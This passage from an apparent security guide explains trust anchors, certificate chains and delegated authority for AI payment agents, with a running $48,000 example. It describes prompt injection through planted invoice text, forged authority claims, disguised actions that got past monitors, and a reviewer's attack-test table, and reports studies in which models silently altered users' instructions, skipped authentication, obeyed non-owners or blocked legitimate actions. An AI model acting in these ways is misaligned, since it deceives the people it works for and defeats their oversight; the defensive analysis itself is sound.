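| --- | --- | --- |
| S's credential | With the payment order, signed through P and I | R |
| The first copy of R's key | From the manufacturer, confirmed by phone | The person who confirmed it, and the source of her number |
| Updates to R's key | From a web address at manufacturer.example | Public certificate authorities and the domain's registrar |
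| The verification software | Automatic updates | The vendor's signing key |
| The current time | A time server | Whoever runs the server, and the network in between |
| Answers from Q's language model | The internet, from the company that hosts it | The host and the public certificate authorities |

The supplier believed it trusted only R for this purpose. The third row is the worst surprise, because the two companies confirmed R's key by phone, but the call protects only the first five minutes if Q's software fetches updates every five minutes from an ordinary secured website. SPIFFE offers an alternative in which the server proves its identity with a certificate from its own trust domain, and the supplier checks that certificate against the key it already has. A false web certificate is then not enough to replace R. The companies still need a plan in case R's own key is stolen.

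S's credential lasts an hour, so an attacker who can set Q's clock back can make Q accept it after it expires. The last row has no signature chain. An attacker with a false certificate for the model's host could write the answers Q acts on, and every payment order would still verify.

Step 5 finds dependencies that people forget to list. If updates to R's key stop when the engineer removes all public certificate authorities from the test system, the updates depend on those authorities, even if the design document says otherwise. The supplier probably can't remove every inherited anchor, but it can decide which ones may replace R and which may only cause a delay. Very few should be allowed to replace R.

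### Signs that delivery has gone wrong

The clearest sign that a root key was delivered incorrectly is that two organisations hold different fingerprints for it. Suppliers rarely compare fingerprints with each other, so the manufacturer should print the root key's fingerprint in its contracts and ask each supplier to read back the one it holds once a year.

Another sign is that genuine credentials stop working. If a fraudster has replaced R's key with his own, the manufacturer's real agents will suddenly fail verification, and somebody will complain. It is dangerous to respond by downloading the key again from the same place. A careful fraudster will add his key beside the genuine one so that nothing fails. The supplier's software should therefore report any increase in the number of keys it holds for a partner, even when every check passes.

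Other signs appear before any damage. A new key may turn up before its announced start date, or the trust store may contain an anchor whose acceptance record nobody can find. Public logs may show a web certificate for manufacturer.example that the manufacturer never requested. An urgent email may ask the supplier to replace R today and give a phone number for confirming the fingerprint, in which case the engineer should call the number in the contract instead.

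## Binding agents, permissions and actions to the root

S sends the supplier an order to pay $48,000 together with three certificates: R's for I, I's for P, and P's for S. The supplier has R's genuine key in its trust store, so it can check the certificates and get S's public key from them. It then uses S's key to check the signature on the order. A valid signature shows that the order came from S and that nobody altered it on the way. The supplier needs a separate check to find out whether S may make the payment.

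### Checking the certificates one by one

Most software follows the procedure that Cooper set out in *RFC 5280*, an internet specification from 2008. It has four inputs:

- the chain of certificates, beginning with the one that the anchor signed
- the current time
- the anchor's name and public key, which here are R's
- the relying party's own limits, such as the names and policies it accepts

The relying party chooses the anchor, and the validation procedure is the same whichever it chooses. One implementation, the *validate_path* function documented on docs.rs, returns an error if the list of anchors is empty. Ashmore and Wallace add the anchor's own limits as an input, which changes the starting values but not the later steps.

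The supplier's software starts with R's key as the current key, R as the expected issuer, and 2 as the number of intermediates it will still accept. It then takes each certificate in turn:

1. Verify the signature with the current key.
2. Check that the current time falls between the certificate's start and end dates.
3. Check that the issuer has not revoked the certificate.
4. Check that the issuer's name in the certificate is the expected one.
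5. Compare the subject's name with the permitted and excluded names, and the certificate's policies with the accepted ones.
6. Reject the certificate if it has a critical extension that the software doesn't support.
7. If another certificate follows, check that this one marks its subject as an issuer and that the number of intermediates left is above zero. Subtract one, adopt any tighter limits in the certificate, and make the subject's key the current key and its name the expected issuer.

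If every certificate passes, the output is the last subject's public key and the policies under which the chain is valid. Otherwise, the output is a failure and the reason.

In the example, R's key verifies I's certificate, I's key verifies P's, and P's key verifies S's. The number of intermediates left falls to 1 after I and to 0 after P. S comes last, so step 7 doesn't apply to it. But if S used its key to sign a certificate for a fraudster's agent, every signature in the longer chain would be correct, and only the checks in step 7 would stop it.

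P, however, has to be an issuer because it signs S's certificate, and that gives a program that reads invoices a lot of power. Someone who stole P's key could certify new agents under any name that P's certificate allows, so I should restrict the certificate to a narrow range of names, such as those below purchasing.manufacturer.example.

For step 3, issuers usually publish a signed list of revoked certificates. Cooper encourages them to include the reason for each revocation and, if known, the date the certificate became unsafe. Suppose I revokes P's certificate at 3 p.m. because somebody copied P's key at 11 a.m. If the list gives the earlier time, the supplier knows to recheck the orders from those four hours. If I revoked the certificate only because P no longer does the purchasing, the earlier orders are still valid. S's certificate lasts one hour, so it will normally expire before a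 daily list could include it. I's certificate lasts for months, so the supplier can't rely on it expiring first.

The procedure doesn't examine R's own certificate, because the anchor is an input and not part of the chain. An end date in that certificate therefore has no effect unless the supplier's software checks it separately. Someone at the supplier also has to note in a calendar when the manufacturer's statement about R expires.

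### How a federation does it

OpenID Federation's software starts at the agent and works upward. If the supplier belonged to an industry federation, the chain for its invoicing agent Q would contain four signed statements:

1. Q's statement about itself, with its public keys and the name of the authority above it
2. the supplier's statement about Q
3. the federation operator's statement about the supplier
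4. the operator's statement about itself

The software downloads each statement from the address that the previous one leads to, until it reaches an anchor it already accepts. The operator's key verifies statements 3 and 4, the supplier's key verifies statement 2, and Q's key verifies statement 1. Each statement has a start and an end time. Hedberg and colleagues give an example valid for exactly seven days.

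Both sides have to agree to the relationship. The software rejects the supplier's statement about Q unless Q's own statement lists the supplier as its superior. In an ordinary certificate chain, only the issuer signs, so an authority can certify a company that never asked to be certified.

After checking the signatures, the software applies the federation's rules from the top down. An authority can fix settings for the member directly below it, or set a policy for everyone further down. In Hedberg and colleagues' example, the Norwegian login federation Feide issues a statement about a university. The statement permits three signing algorithms for login services and at most two intermediates between Feide and the service at the end of the chain. If a service declares a fourth algorithm, the software removes that algorithm. The university can add a policy that permits only two of the three,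 but it can't permit an algorithm that Feide excluded.

A company can use such policies to control which algorithms and login methods its agents offer. The output is still a key and some settings, so the manufacturer needs another mechanism to limit payments.

### From identity to authority

Authorisation software usually checks whether one named party may perform one action. Delegation involves several parties, so checking only the most recent caller does not show whose authority that caller is using. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes checking each action against the whole chain of parties, which it calls a *composite principal*.

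Each link *i* in the chain records four things: a party *p*ᵢ, the set of permissions *K*ᵢ that the party held when it delegated, the time of the delegation, and how long it lasts. The delegator signs each step, and an issuing authority signs the first. Two rules apply at every step. The new permissions must be a subset of the old ones, *K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ, and they can't last longer. The authority of the agent at the end is whatever all the unexpired grants have in common:

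K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

If everyone has followed the subset rule, this intersection is the last grant. Computing it is still useful because someone may have broken the rule. Suppose a thief with P's key signs S a grant of $90,000. Tallam's design rejects the grant as malformed, and even software that missed the error would compute an intersection of at most $60,000.

The intersection also helps with an old problem called the *confused deputy*, in which a program with a lot of authority misuses it for a caller with little. If an agent that may spend $500 on stationery asks P to pay $48,000, P's own limit would allow the payment, but the stationery agent is part of the chain, so P can pay at most $500 on its behalf.

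Tallam defines a permission as a resource, an operation, a set of conditions and a lifetime. Taken literally, this definition makes "pay up to $60,000" and "pay up to $50,000" different permissions, so their intersection is empty. Software therefore has to intersect the sets of payments that the two grants allow, which leaves every payment up to $50,000.

### The payment, checked

Suppose I issues P's credential at 9 a.m., valid for 24 hours, and P issues S's at 10 a.m., valid for one hour. The table shows what happens to four orders from S.

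| S's order | P's grant: up to $60,000, until 9 a.m. tomorrow | S's grant: up to $50,000, this supplier only, until 11 a.m. | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 to the supplier at 10:20 | Allows it | Allows it | Passes |
| $55,000 to the supplier at 10:20 | Allows it | Over the limit | Fails |
| $48,000 to the supplier at 11:05 | Allows it | Expired | Fails |
| $48,000 to another company at 10:20 | Allows it | Wrong payee | Fails |

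P could pay the $55,000 itself or sign a new credential for S with a higher limit, but S can do neither. Tallam's design has alternatives to refusing an action, such as pausing it, referring it to a person or changing it. Referring the $55,000 payment to the finance department seems reasonable. Automatically cutting it to $50,000 would leave the supplier's invoice part-paid, and nobody would know why.

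Both companies have reason to run this check, but the supplier has less because it wants to be paid. The manufacturer should have its bank or payment service check the same chain before sending any payment.

Tallam's chain doesn't prevent overspending when a limit is cut after delegation. If the manufacturer cuts P's limit to $20,000 at 10:15, S can still pay $50,000 until 11 a.m., because the chain records the limit P had when it delegated. Someone has to revoke S's grant as well, or accept the risk until then.

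The other problem is that separate grants and payments can add up to more than the limit, as with the manufacturer's ten purchasing agents. P can give $50,000 each to S and two more payment agents without breaking the subset rule, and S could send two $48,000 orders, each of which would pass. Attenuation limits each grant and each payment, but limiting the total requires someone to keep a running balance.

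Tallam's test program followed the subset rule in every trial and made each decision in under ten microseconds. The wider guarantees rest on structural arguments rather than formal proofs, and a full test with live agents has not yet been done.

### Tokens that agents can narrow themselves

P should be able to give S a smaller grant without going back to I every time. With OAuth, the usual system for granting programs access to online services, only the central server can narrow a grant. Many agents work without even that level of access control. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the popular Model Context Protocol (MCP), none of which required authentication.

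In Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, agents can add signed blocks to a token but can't remove any. The first block records who started the task and sets the tools the agent may use, a budget, an end time and the number of times agents may delegate. An agent that delegates adds a block with narrower limits and a reason, and signs it with its own key. In one example, the budget falls from $5.00 to $0.50 and then to $0.10. When the work is done, the last agent can add a block with a hash of the result and the cost.

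Prakash ran 600 attacks, 100 of each of six types: using a tool outside the grant, delegating too many times, presenting an expired token, using the wrong key, leaving the reason blank, and altering the token. The protocol rejected all 600. A system using ordinary signed tokens rejected 400, and an unsigned system rejected none. The comparison slightly favors the new protocol, because the 200 attacks that ordinary tokens missed involved delegation limits and blank reasons, which they have no rules about. The experiment shows that the software enforces its own rules, but it didn't test the other methods an attacker would try.

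The protocol added very little delay, only 0.22 milliseconds for a tool call on one machine. In a job where two agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, it added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds.

To verify the first block, a relying party downloads the signer's public key from a web address at the signer's domain, so the registrar and the public certificate authorities are inherited anchors here too. Prakash expects a signature on the downloaded file to expose a hijacked domain, unless the attacker also has the agent's private key. But the key that verifies the signature is in the same file, so for a relying party that has not seen the key before, the signature proves no more than a self-signed certificate does.

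Prakash acknowledges the other gaps. Someone who captures a token can use it until it expires, and the software doesn't enforce revocation. The budget is a ceiling for each token, not a running balance, so S's two orders for $48,000 would both pass here too.

### Certificates that cover an agent's tools

P's grant to S can stay the same while S changes. An engineer might connect S to a web browser or a new database, or switch it to another model, and an ordinary certificate would remain valid. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, puts a hash of the agent's complete set of tools into its certificate, along with its model's provider, name and version. Before each use, the verifier hashes the current set of tools and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If they differ, the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises a new certificate. The verifier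 also checks the chain, the agent's limits and revocation.

Zhou tested this with seven attacks on a research assistant made of five agents that used Claude models. In three attacks, an agent acquired an extra tool, used a different model from the one certified, or acted without a valid certificate. Three others swapped a tool's code, altered a log entry, or delegated through too many levels. In the last, an agent with a valid certificate returned the attacker's text in place of the model's answer. The system detected all seven attacks, while OAuth and ordinary activity logs detected none. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.3% per run. The checks took about 10 milliseconds of a one-minute run.

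Zhou used only seven scenarios, chosen to match the defences. The system caught the last one by running the certified model again on the same input and comparing the two texts. This method may not work widely, because models don't always give the same answer twice. When nine models repeated their own work, their average similarity scores ranged from 0.169 to 0.987, where 1 means identical text. The test used a threshold of 0.85, so an honest agent using one of the less consistent models would often fail. Zhou recommends setting the threshold for each type of task.

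The hash is reliable only if the list of tools used to compute it is accurate. If S reports its own tools, a compromised S can report the old list, so a gateway that carries all of S's calls should compile the list instead. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor can change the program without changing the hash.

Zhou assumes that no attacker controls a certificate authority, a person or an organisation in the chain, so the experiment does not test a compromised root. An attacker with R's key could certify an agent with any tools, and the hash would still match.

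### Signing what the agent sent

A credential shows what an agent was allowed to do. After an incident, the manufacturer and the supplier will also want to know what the agent sent and who gave it the job. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) have the company that runs an agent sign a hash of each output as it leaves. The signing program is separate from the language model, which never has access to the key.

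Liu and Yu also compare ways of recording delegation between companies. Suppose the supplier asks a haulage firm's agent, H, to deliver the goods. In the simplest format, H signs a record that refers to the supplier's earlier record. A thief with H's key can sign a record saying that the manufacturer hired H, because the format doesn't require the manufacturer's signature. In the format they recommend, both companies sign every delegation between them, so the false record is invalid. No format prevents the forgery if the thief has both companies' keys.

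Liu and Yu gave their software 27,000 invalid records, such as chains with a missing link or a link from another chain, and it rejected all of them. They call this a test of the program, not a measure of security, which is fair, since they wrote the list of attacks. They also tried the stolen-key attack, and only the format with both signatures stopped it.

In a small workflow on one computer, the average task took 813.1 milliseconds with both signatures and 770.8 without any. The simpler format took longer, at 826.2 milliseconds, so with 30 tasks for each version, much of the difference may be chance. On three Amazon servers, creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0. The delegation fails if the delegating company isn't online to sign it.

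Each relying party in the design keeps its own register of approved companies' keys instead of sharing a root with the others, so each entry is a trust anchor for that party. Liu and Yu assume that somebody controls admission to the register, that the signing program can be trusted and that the verifier does all its checks. If companies could register themselves, a fraudster could register under a look-alike name.

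### Authorising one payment at a time

S's credential allows any number of payments within its limits, but a stricter system can authorise one exact payment. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company ChainIT would do this. The software puts the payer, payee, bank account, amount, currency, fees, a unique number and the period of validity into a fixed format and hashes them, and the approval refers to that hash. If the supplier's account number changes after the finance director approves the payment, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies.

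The system also keeps a running balance, which attenuation lacks. Suppose two copies of S each see $50,000 available and try to pay $48,000 at the same moment. The system reserves $48,000 for the first request before doing anything else, which leaves $2,000, so the second request fails. The system then issues a credential that is valid only for the first payment, and the payment service cancels the credential on use.

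Blackburn and colleagues illustrate the design with a scenario rather than an experiment, and ChainIT sells the product, so a buyer should ask for test results. The idea is sound, though, and the manufacturer can use it without ChainIT. Its payment service could keep a balance for P and for all agents together, and reserve money before accepting an order. The root's role is the same as before, because someone who could alter the record of who holds authority could obtain valid approvals for false payments.

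### What binding can't establish

All these checks can succeed when the agent has misunderstood its task. Suppose P tells S to pay the May invoice, and S pays the April one again. Both invoices are for $48,000 and come from the same supplier. S has the authority to pay, the signatures are correct, and the log accurately records the payment. Detecting the mistake requires something other than a certificate, such as a purchasing system that marks invoices as paid.

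Manipulated input is harder to deal with. Text planted in an invoice can persuade S to pay for goods that never arrived, as in the earlier example. Tallam's defence against the confused deputy doesn't apply, because whoever wrote the text isn't in the delegation chain, so their lack of authority doesn't reduce S's. S's limits still apply, but they only stop it from paying a stranger, not from paying the supplier early. Zhou cites attacks on an unprotected research agent in which planted content succeeded every time. Zhou's system doesn't prevent such attacks, but its log can help an investigator find where the text came in. Liu and Yu's software would sign the resulting order, and the signature would correctly show that S sent it.

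An agent can also act badly even when it understands everything and nobody has deceived it. S could pay every invoice on the first possible day and leave the company short of cash, or approve a price that any human buyer would have questioned. Prakash says the protocol does not aim to prevent misuse within the granted limits, or collusion between agents that stay within their limits.

Rules about sequences of actions can prevent some of this. Tallam's design can take an agent's earlier actions into account, for example by forbidding it to send messages outside the company after it has read a confidential file. The manufacturer could require a delivery record from its warehouse system before S pays, and refuse to accept one that S found in a document. This rule would stop S from paying for goods that never arrived, whatever led it to treat them as delivered. The rule depends on the warehouse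 record being independent of S, so S must not be able to write to the warehouse system.

### Failures a reviewer can look for

Reviewers should first consider stolen credentials. A *bearer token* works for anyone who has it. S's certificates are not secret, since S sends them with every order, so the supplier must also require proof that the sender has S's private key. S proves this by signing each order, which should include a unique number and the supplier's name. The supplier must keep track of the numbers it has seen, or a thief could resend a signed order.

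The table lists tests that a reviewer can run with harmless test agents.

| Failure | Test |
| --- | --- |
| A stolen credential works | Copy a credential to another computer, without the private key, and send an order from there. |
| A repeated order works | Send the same signed order twice. |
| A missing limit means no limit | Present a credential with no amount, payee or end time. |
| Nobody checks revocation | Revoke an agent's certificate and time how long the supplier goes on accepting it. |
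| Any agent can issue certificates | Use an ordinary agent's key to certify a new agent. |
| The sender can choose the root | Send a complete chain that ends in a root made that morning. |
| The software looks only at the last grant | Have P sign a grant that is larger than its own. |
| Limits apply to each order but not to the total | Send two orders at the same moment that together exceed the ceiling. |
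| The software checks only at login | Open a connection before a credential expires and send an order afterwards. |
| The signature doesn't cover the details | Change the amount or the account number after the agent has signed. |

The system should refuse in every case, and the log should show the reason and the full chain. If the log contains only S's name, no one can later find out from it that P granted too much.

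The second part of the revocation test is to block access to the list of revoked certificates. Some software then accepts every certificate, so an attacker who can interrupt the network can also defeat a revocation. Software that refuses every certificate is safer but stops trade whenever the list is unavailable. Blackburn and colleagues base the check on risk, using a recent copy of the status for routine payments and a live check for dangerous ones. The supplier could likewise release $200 of spare parts using yesterday's list but hold $48,000 of goods until it can get today's.

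## How a language-model agent recognises its root authority

The supplier's software verifies S's certificates by calculation, and no wording in a payment order can change the result. S, by contrast, uses a language model to work out whose instructions to follow. The model receives one long text, which may include the manufacturer's rules, P's request, an invoice and the results of earlier steps, and produces a continuation. During training, it learned to give some of these more weight than others.

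A language model that checks a signature still relies on whoever trained it and whoever assembles its input. Suppose an invoice contains a line attributed to the model's developer, with a signature attached. Real keys are too long for the model to do the arithmetic itself, so it would have to call a program, and the answer would come back as more text. The model can't verify that the word "valid" came from that program. It also needs the developer's true public key, which it could only read in its input or recall from training.

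In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, every message has a role label, such as developer, user or tool. The application sets the role, and the model can't change it. An ordinary login may link the role to a real person, but the model receives only the label. Developers can even insert earlier "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can fill in every role.

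The model's trust in its developer is therefore assumed, like the supplier's trust in R, but it is harder to inspect or remove. Nobody can list the parties a model trusts. The supplier can delete R's key from its trust store in a minute, but the manufacturer can't delete its model's deference to the developer that way, because training spread it across billions of parameters.

### How developers rank authority

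Outsiders can at least read what the developers intended. OpenAI's ranking has six levels, shown here with examples for S.

| Level | What belongs there | Example for S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Rules in the Spec that no message can override | Don't help anyone build a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group of users | Stricter rules for younger users |
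| Developer | Instructions from the company that built the application | Pay only after the warehouse confirms delivery |
| User | Instructions from whoever sets the task | Pay the May invoice |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | Write in a neutral tone |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | The text of the invoice |

S may take the amount and due date from an invoice, but it should ignore any instruction written there unless someone higher up has given the document authority. For example, the manufacturer could tell S to obey hold notices from the warehouse system.

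OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own messages below its root rules. In one of its examples, the model should refuse a system message that announces a safety-testing mode and tells it to ignore every policy. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default. It should also follow only the version of the Spec it was trained on. A new edition, whether forged or genuine, therefore has no authority over a model that wasn't trained on it. To change a root rule, OpenAI has to rewrite it and retrain the model.

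OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root rules. However, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. In a new section, OpenAI tells the model to accept correction and shutdown, and to report evidence that someone has compromised its oversight.

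Anthropic ranks parties more loosely. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses "principal" for anyone whose instructions its model Claude should act on. Trust generally declines from Anthropic to operators (the companies that build on Claude) to users, but users have some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should refuse even Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously unethical, and a few absolute prohibitions apply whoever is asking. As with any trust anchor, the reason for accepting Anthropic's authority comes from outside the system. The constitution justifies the company's final say on safety by current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for Claude, and not by any special wisdom on the company's part.

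Under the constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, which rarely intervenes in conversations. If Claude has strong evidence that the normal hierarchy has broken down, for example because someone has stolen the model, it should withdraw its help and become passive. It still shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes.

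These rules probably give limited protection against a capable thief, who can retrain a stolen model or control everything it reads. Under these rules, a fraudster who can't persuade S to pay him might instead convince it that its hierarchy is compromised, and it would then stop paying anyone. A day of late payments would cost the manufacturer much less than the theft of $48,000.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

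OpenAI makes changes easier to follow than Anthropic does. It publishes dated versions of the Spec and a public changelog, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes, so anyone can see that the side-effects rule moved. Anthropic also publishes its constitution, and on the document's web page, *Claude’s Constitution*, it promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the text, for instance in the reports it issues with its models. The first question Mowshowitz raises about the constitution in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* is how and when Anthropic will amend it.

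Critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, object that the constitution borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product, while Anthropic keeps the ultimate power. They are right about the power, which OpenAI also keeps over its own models. Publishing a ranking gives the manufacturer no say in it, but it lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its models' behaviour, much as Mozilla's volunteers compared Entrust's promises with its conduct. However, the documents are harder to audit than a certificate authority's practice statement. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports little independent guidance on how to write them and lists eight open problems.

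### How agents handle claims of authority

Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Experiments give some idea of the gap, but few directly test claims of identity.

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues gave agents cryptographic identities and third-party credentials so that two agents could authenticate each other before working together. The cryptography worked, but it offered no protection if the agents skipped the authentication, which they sometimes agreed to do when the language models alone controlled the procedure.

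*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tested agents that had email accounts, files and the ability to run commands. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some were vulnerable to impersonation. The eleven case studies show that these failures happen outside toy problems, but not how often.

Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, measured how much weight an agent gives to a text because of where it appears. Wu built 40 small software projects. In each, an instruction file specified one programming convention while the existing code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project, in 320 runs altogether. In half the runs, the user's own instruction file also included a sentence that gave the existing code precedence.

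Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed the old code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests failed afterwards in 17 of those 20. With the sentence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every test passed.

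Wu's explanation is that the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code as a tool result, and that models learn to rank tool results below instructions. This fits OpenAI's published levels of authority, but Wu didn't retrain a model to test it. The agents may also have preferred the file because it states a rule outright, whereas they would have to infer one from the habits in the code.

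Either way, anyone who can edit S's instruction file can redirect S without using or changing a key. The manufacturer should protect that file as carefully as a trust store. It could sign each version and have ordinary software check the signature before loading the file. The model still wouldn't check anything itself, but it would read only approved instructions.

Another possible remedy is to train or instruct an agent to respect its operator's limits. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Governable Individuals* with three small open models, using 14 scenarios and five repetitions. For comparison, they gave other copies of the models shuffled rules with no usable content. The models given the real rules behaved at best slightly differently from those given the shuffled ones. Mistral, the model with the most favourable results, committed the fewest violations when given the real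 rule but also blocked the most legitimate actions. It had become more cautious in general but had not learned the particular rule.

Two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made reasonable choices with or without the rule. Qin and colleagues conclude that an operator can't rely on a taught rule for authorisation, because the model's own tendencies explain its behaviour. This conclusion seems sensible, but the larger models' results support it less than they appear to, because a rule can't improve choices that are already correct. A more informative test would use an arbitrary rule that no model would follow by default, such as paying a certain supplier only on Thursdays.

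### Moving the checks outside the model

A safer design lets the model propose an action and has other software decide whether to allow it. For the $48,000 payment, it could work like this:

1. S's model fills in a form with the payee, the amount and the invoice number. It has no access to S's private key.
2. A gateway checks S's chain of certificates, its limits and whether anyone has revoked its authority.
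3. The gateway takes the supplier's account number from the manufacturer's records and ignores the one on the invoice.
4. It looks up the delivery in the warehouse system.
5. If everything agrees, a separate program signs the order with S's key and sends it.

The model never decides whether to authenticate anyone, so nobody can persuade it to skip authentication. A false claim of authority in the invoice may still change what S proposes, but it can't change the limits in step 2.

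*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys many systems of this type. One of them, ToolFence, checks where sensitive values in a request came from, as in step 3. In another, SUDP, a custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that the user approved. The paper also distinguishes information from authority. A trusted directory can help S find the right recipient for a report, but being listed there doesn't entitle anyone to receive the report.

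Qin and colleagues tested how closely such a gateway has to look. They ran 32 attacks that disguised forbidden actions against four kinds of monitor:

| What the monitor examines | Attacks wrongly allowed |
| --- | --- |
| The name of the action | 75% |
| Forbidden strings in the request | 50% |
| File paths, before the action runs | 25% |
| What the action touches as it runs | 0% |

The zero is encouraging but doesn't prove that the last monitor is unbeatable. Even if the 32 attacks were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%. They weren't random, since some had already defeated the simpler monitors before the researchers built the last one. Qin and colleagues' guarantee also holds only if the monitor correctly identifies each action's effect, which no general method can do for arbitrary programs. They address this by restricting agents to a fixed set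 of well-defined actions, which suits a payment agent, whose orders have only a few fields, but is much harder for a coding agent that can write and run any program.

### Misuse of valid authority

A gateway can enforce S's limits, but S can still misuse its authority within them. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, call this threat "the valid request made for an invalid reason". One of their examples is "ghost execution", in which an agent's credentials keep working after its task is over. If S pays the invoice five minutes after getting its one-hour credential, it can still make payments during the remaining 55 minutes, though it no longer needs to. The gateway can prevent this by cancelling the credential when the payment goes through.

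A model that quietly changes what it was asked to do is harder to catch. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests each, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a staff policy, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%. In finance and wealth management, the two Claude models together changed 65.4% of the requests.

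When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of these changes, it admitted substituting its own judgement in about three-quarters of them. Some of the changes may have been improvements. A cautious lawyer might also soften a harsh clause, but she would tell her client. Under OpenAI's Spec, a model may object politely and should then respect the user's decision, but the user can't respond if the model doesn't disclose its objection.

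Checking signatures doesn't reveal these changes. Suppose the finance director agrees on payment within 60 days and P drafts a contract that requires it within 30. P was entitled to draft the contract, and its signature is valid. If the director entered the number of days, the price and the parties' names in a form when she made the request, software can compare them with the contract. But software can't easily determine whether a reworded paragraph still means what she wanted, so somebody has to read it.

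### When people have to approve too much

People who are asked to approve too many requests stop reading them, so requiring a person to approve everything important can fail as a safeguard. Qin and colleagues warn that the operator's key and attention become the root of trust in their design, and that "a signature demanded too often degrades into ritual". Bucci and colleagues also warn that people who tire of interruptions grant an agent broad authority so that it will stop asking. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warned that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything.

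Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the manufacturer's agents prepare 200 payments a day, 190 of them under $1,000, and a clerk spends 90 seconds checking each. The work takes her five hours a day, and she catches perhaps 10% of the bad payments. If the agents prepare four bad payments of $48,000 and twenty of $800 in a year, worth $208,000, the company loses 90% of that, or $187,200.

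Now let software approve the 190 small payments, and give the clerk ten minutes for each of the other ten. Her day's work falls to 100 minutes. If this closer look catches 80% of the bad large payments, the expected loss is

0.2 × $192,000 + $16,000 = $54,400

even though nobody looks at the small ones at all. The 80% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The second arrangement is better as long as the closer look catches more than about 11% of the large bad payments.

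Qin and colleagues propose something similar for changes to an agent's powers. An agent can give up authority or learn new skills within its limits without asking, but it can't widen those limits without the operator's signature. A routine extension within a range the operator approved in advance would need only a lighter signature, while anything new would need the full one. They offer this as one possible answer and haven't tested it. At the manufacturer, one finance clerk might raise S's limit from $50,000 to $55,000 for a day, because that is still below P's limit of $60,000. Raising P's own limit above $60,000 would require two executives' signatures and a new version of the company's statement about R.

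A fraudster can also use a pre-approved range to avoid attention. He could split $48,000 into 48 payments of $1,000 if the range allowed payments of that size. The range therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. With a ceiling of $2,000 a day for each supplier, the same theft would take 24 days, and the supplier's statement would probably expose it before then. The agents must not be able to edit the range, and the clerk whose work it reduces should not be able to either.

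Qin and colleagues do not say how many requests a person can handle before signing becomes meaningless. The manufacturer can measure this for its own staff by adding a false payment order to the clerk's queue every week or two, with the bank connection disabled. If the clerk approves most of these orders, it should send her fewer requests before requiring a second signature.

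## Detecting a compromised root and replacing it

Suppose a thief copies R's private key. He certifies an issuing authority of his own, uses it to create a false purchasing agent and a false payment agent, and sends the supplier a payment order for $48,000. The supplier's software follows the chain up to R and finds every signature valid. The thief's signatures are indistinguishable from the manufacturer's because both come from the same key. The supplier ships the goods and has no reason for doubt until several days later, when the money hasn't arrived.

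Designs with more layers have the same weakness at the top. In OpenAgenet, Discovery nodes recompute hashes to detect records that a server has altered, and the Root checks what Registrars send it. No component checks the Root in this way, and Xu concedes that cryptography can't expose a compromised Root. The design also excludes emails, phone calls and manually reviewed forms from the checks that software runs before agents interact. This makes the checks easy to automate, but it leaves out the kind of evidence that could expose a forged record.

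The manufacturer can get such evidence from its partners with little effort. R signs only about two certificates a year, so the manufacturer can easily keep a complete list. Each week, every supplier could send the manufacturer a hash of each certificate from R that its software has accepted. If a hash doesn't match any certificate on the list, either the list is wrong or somebody else has used the key.

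### How four failures came to light

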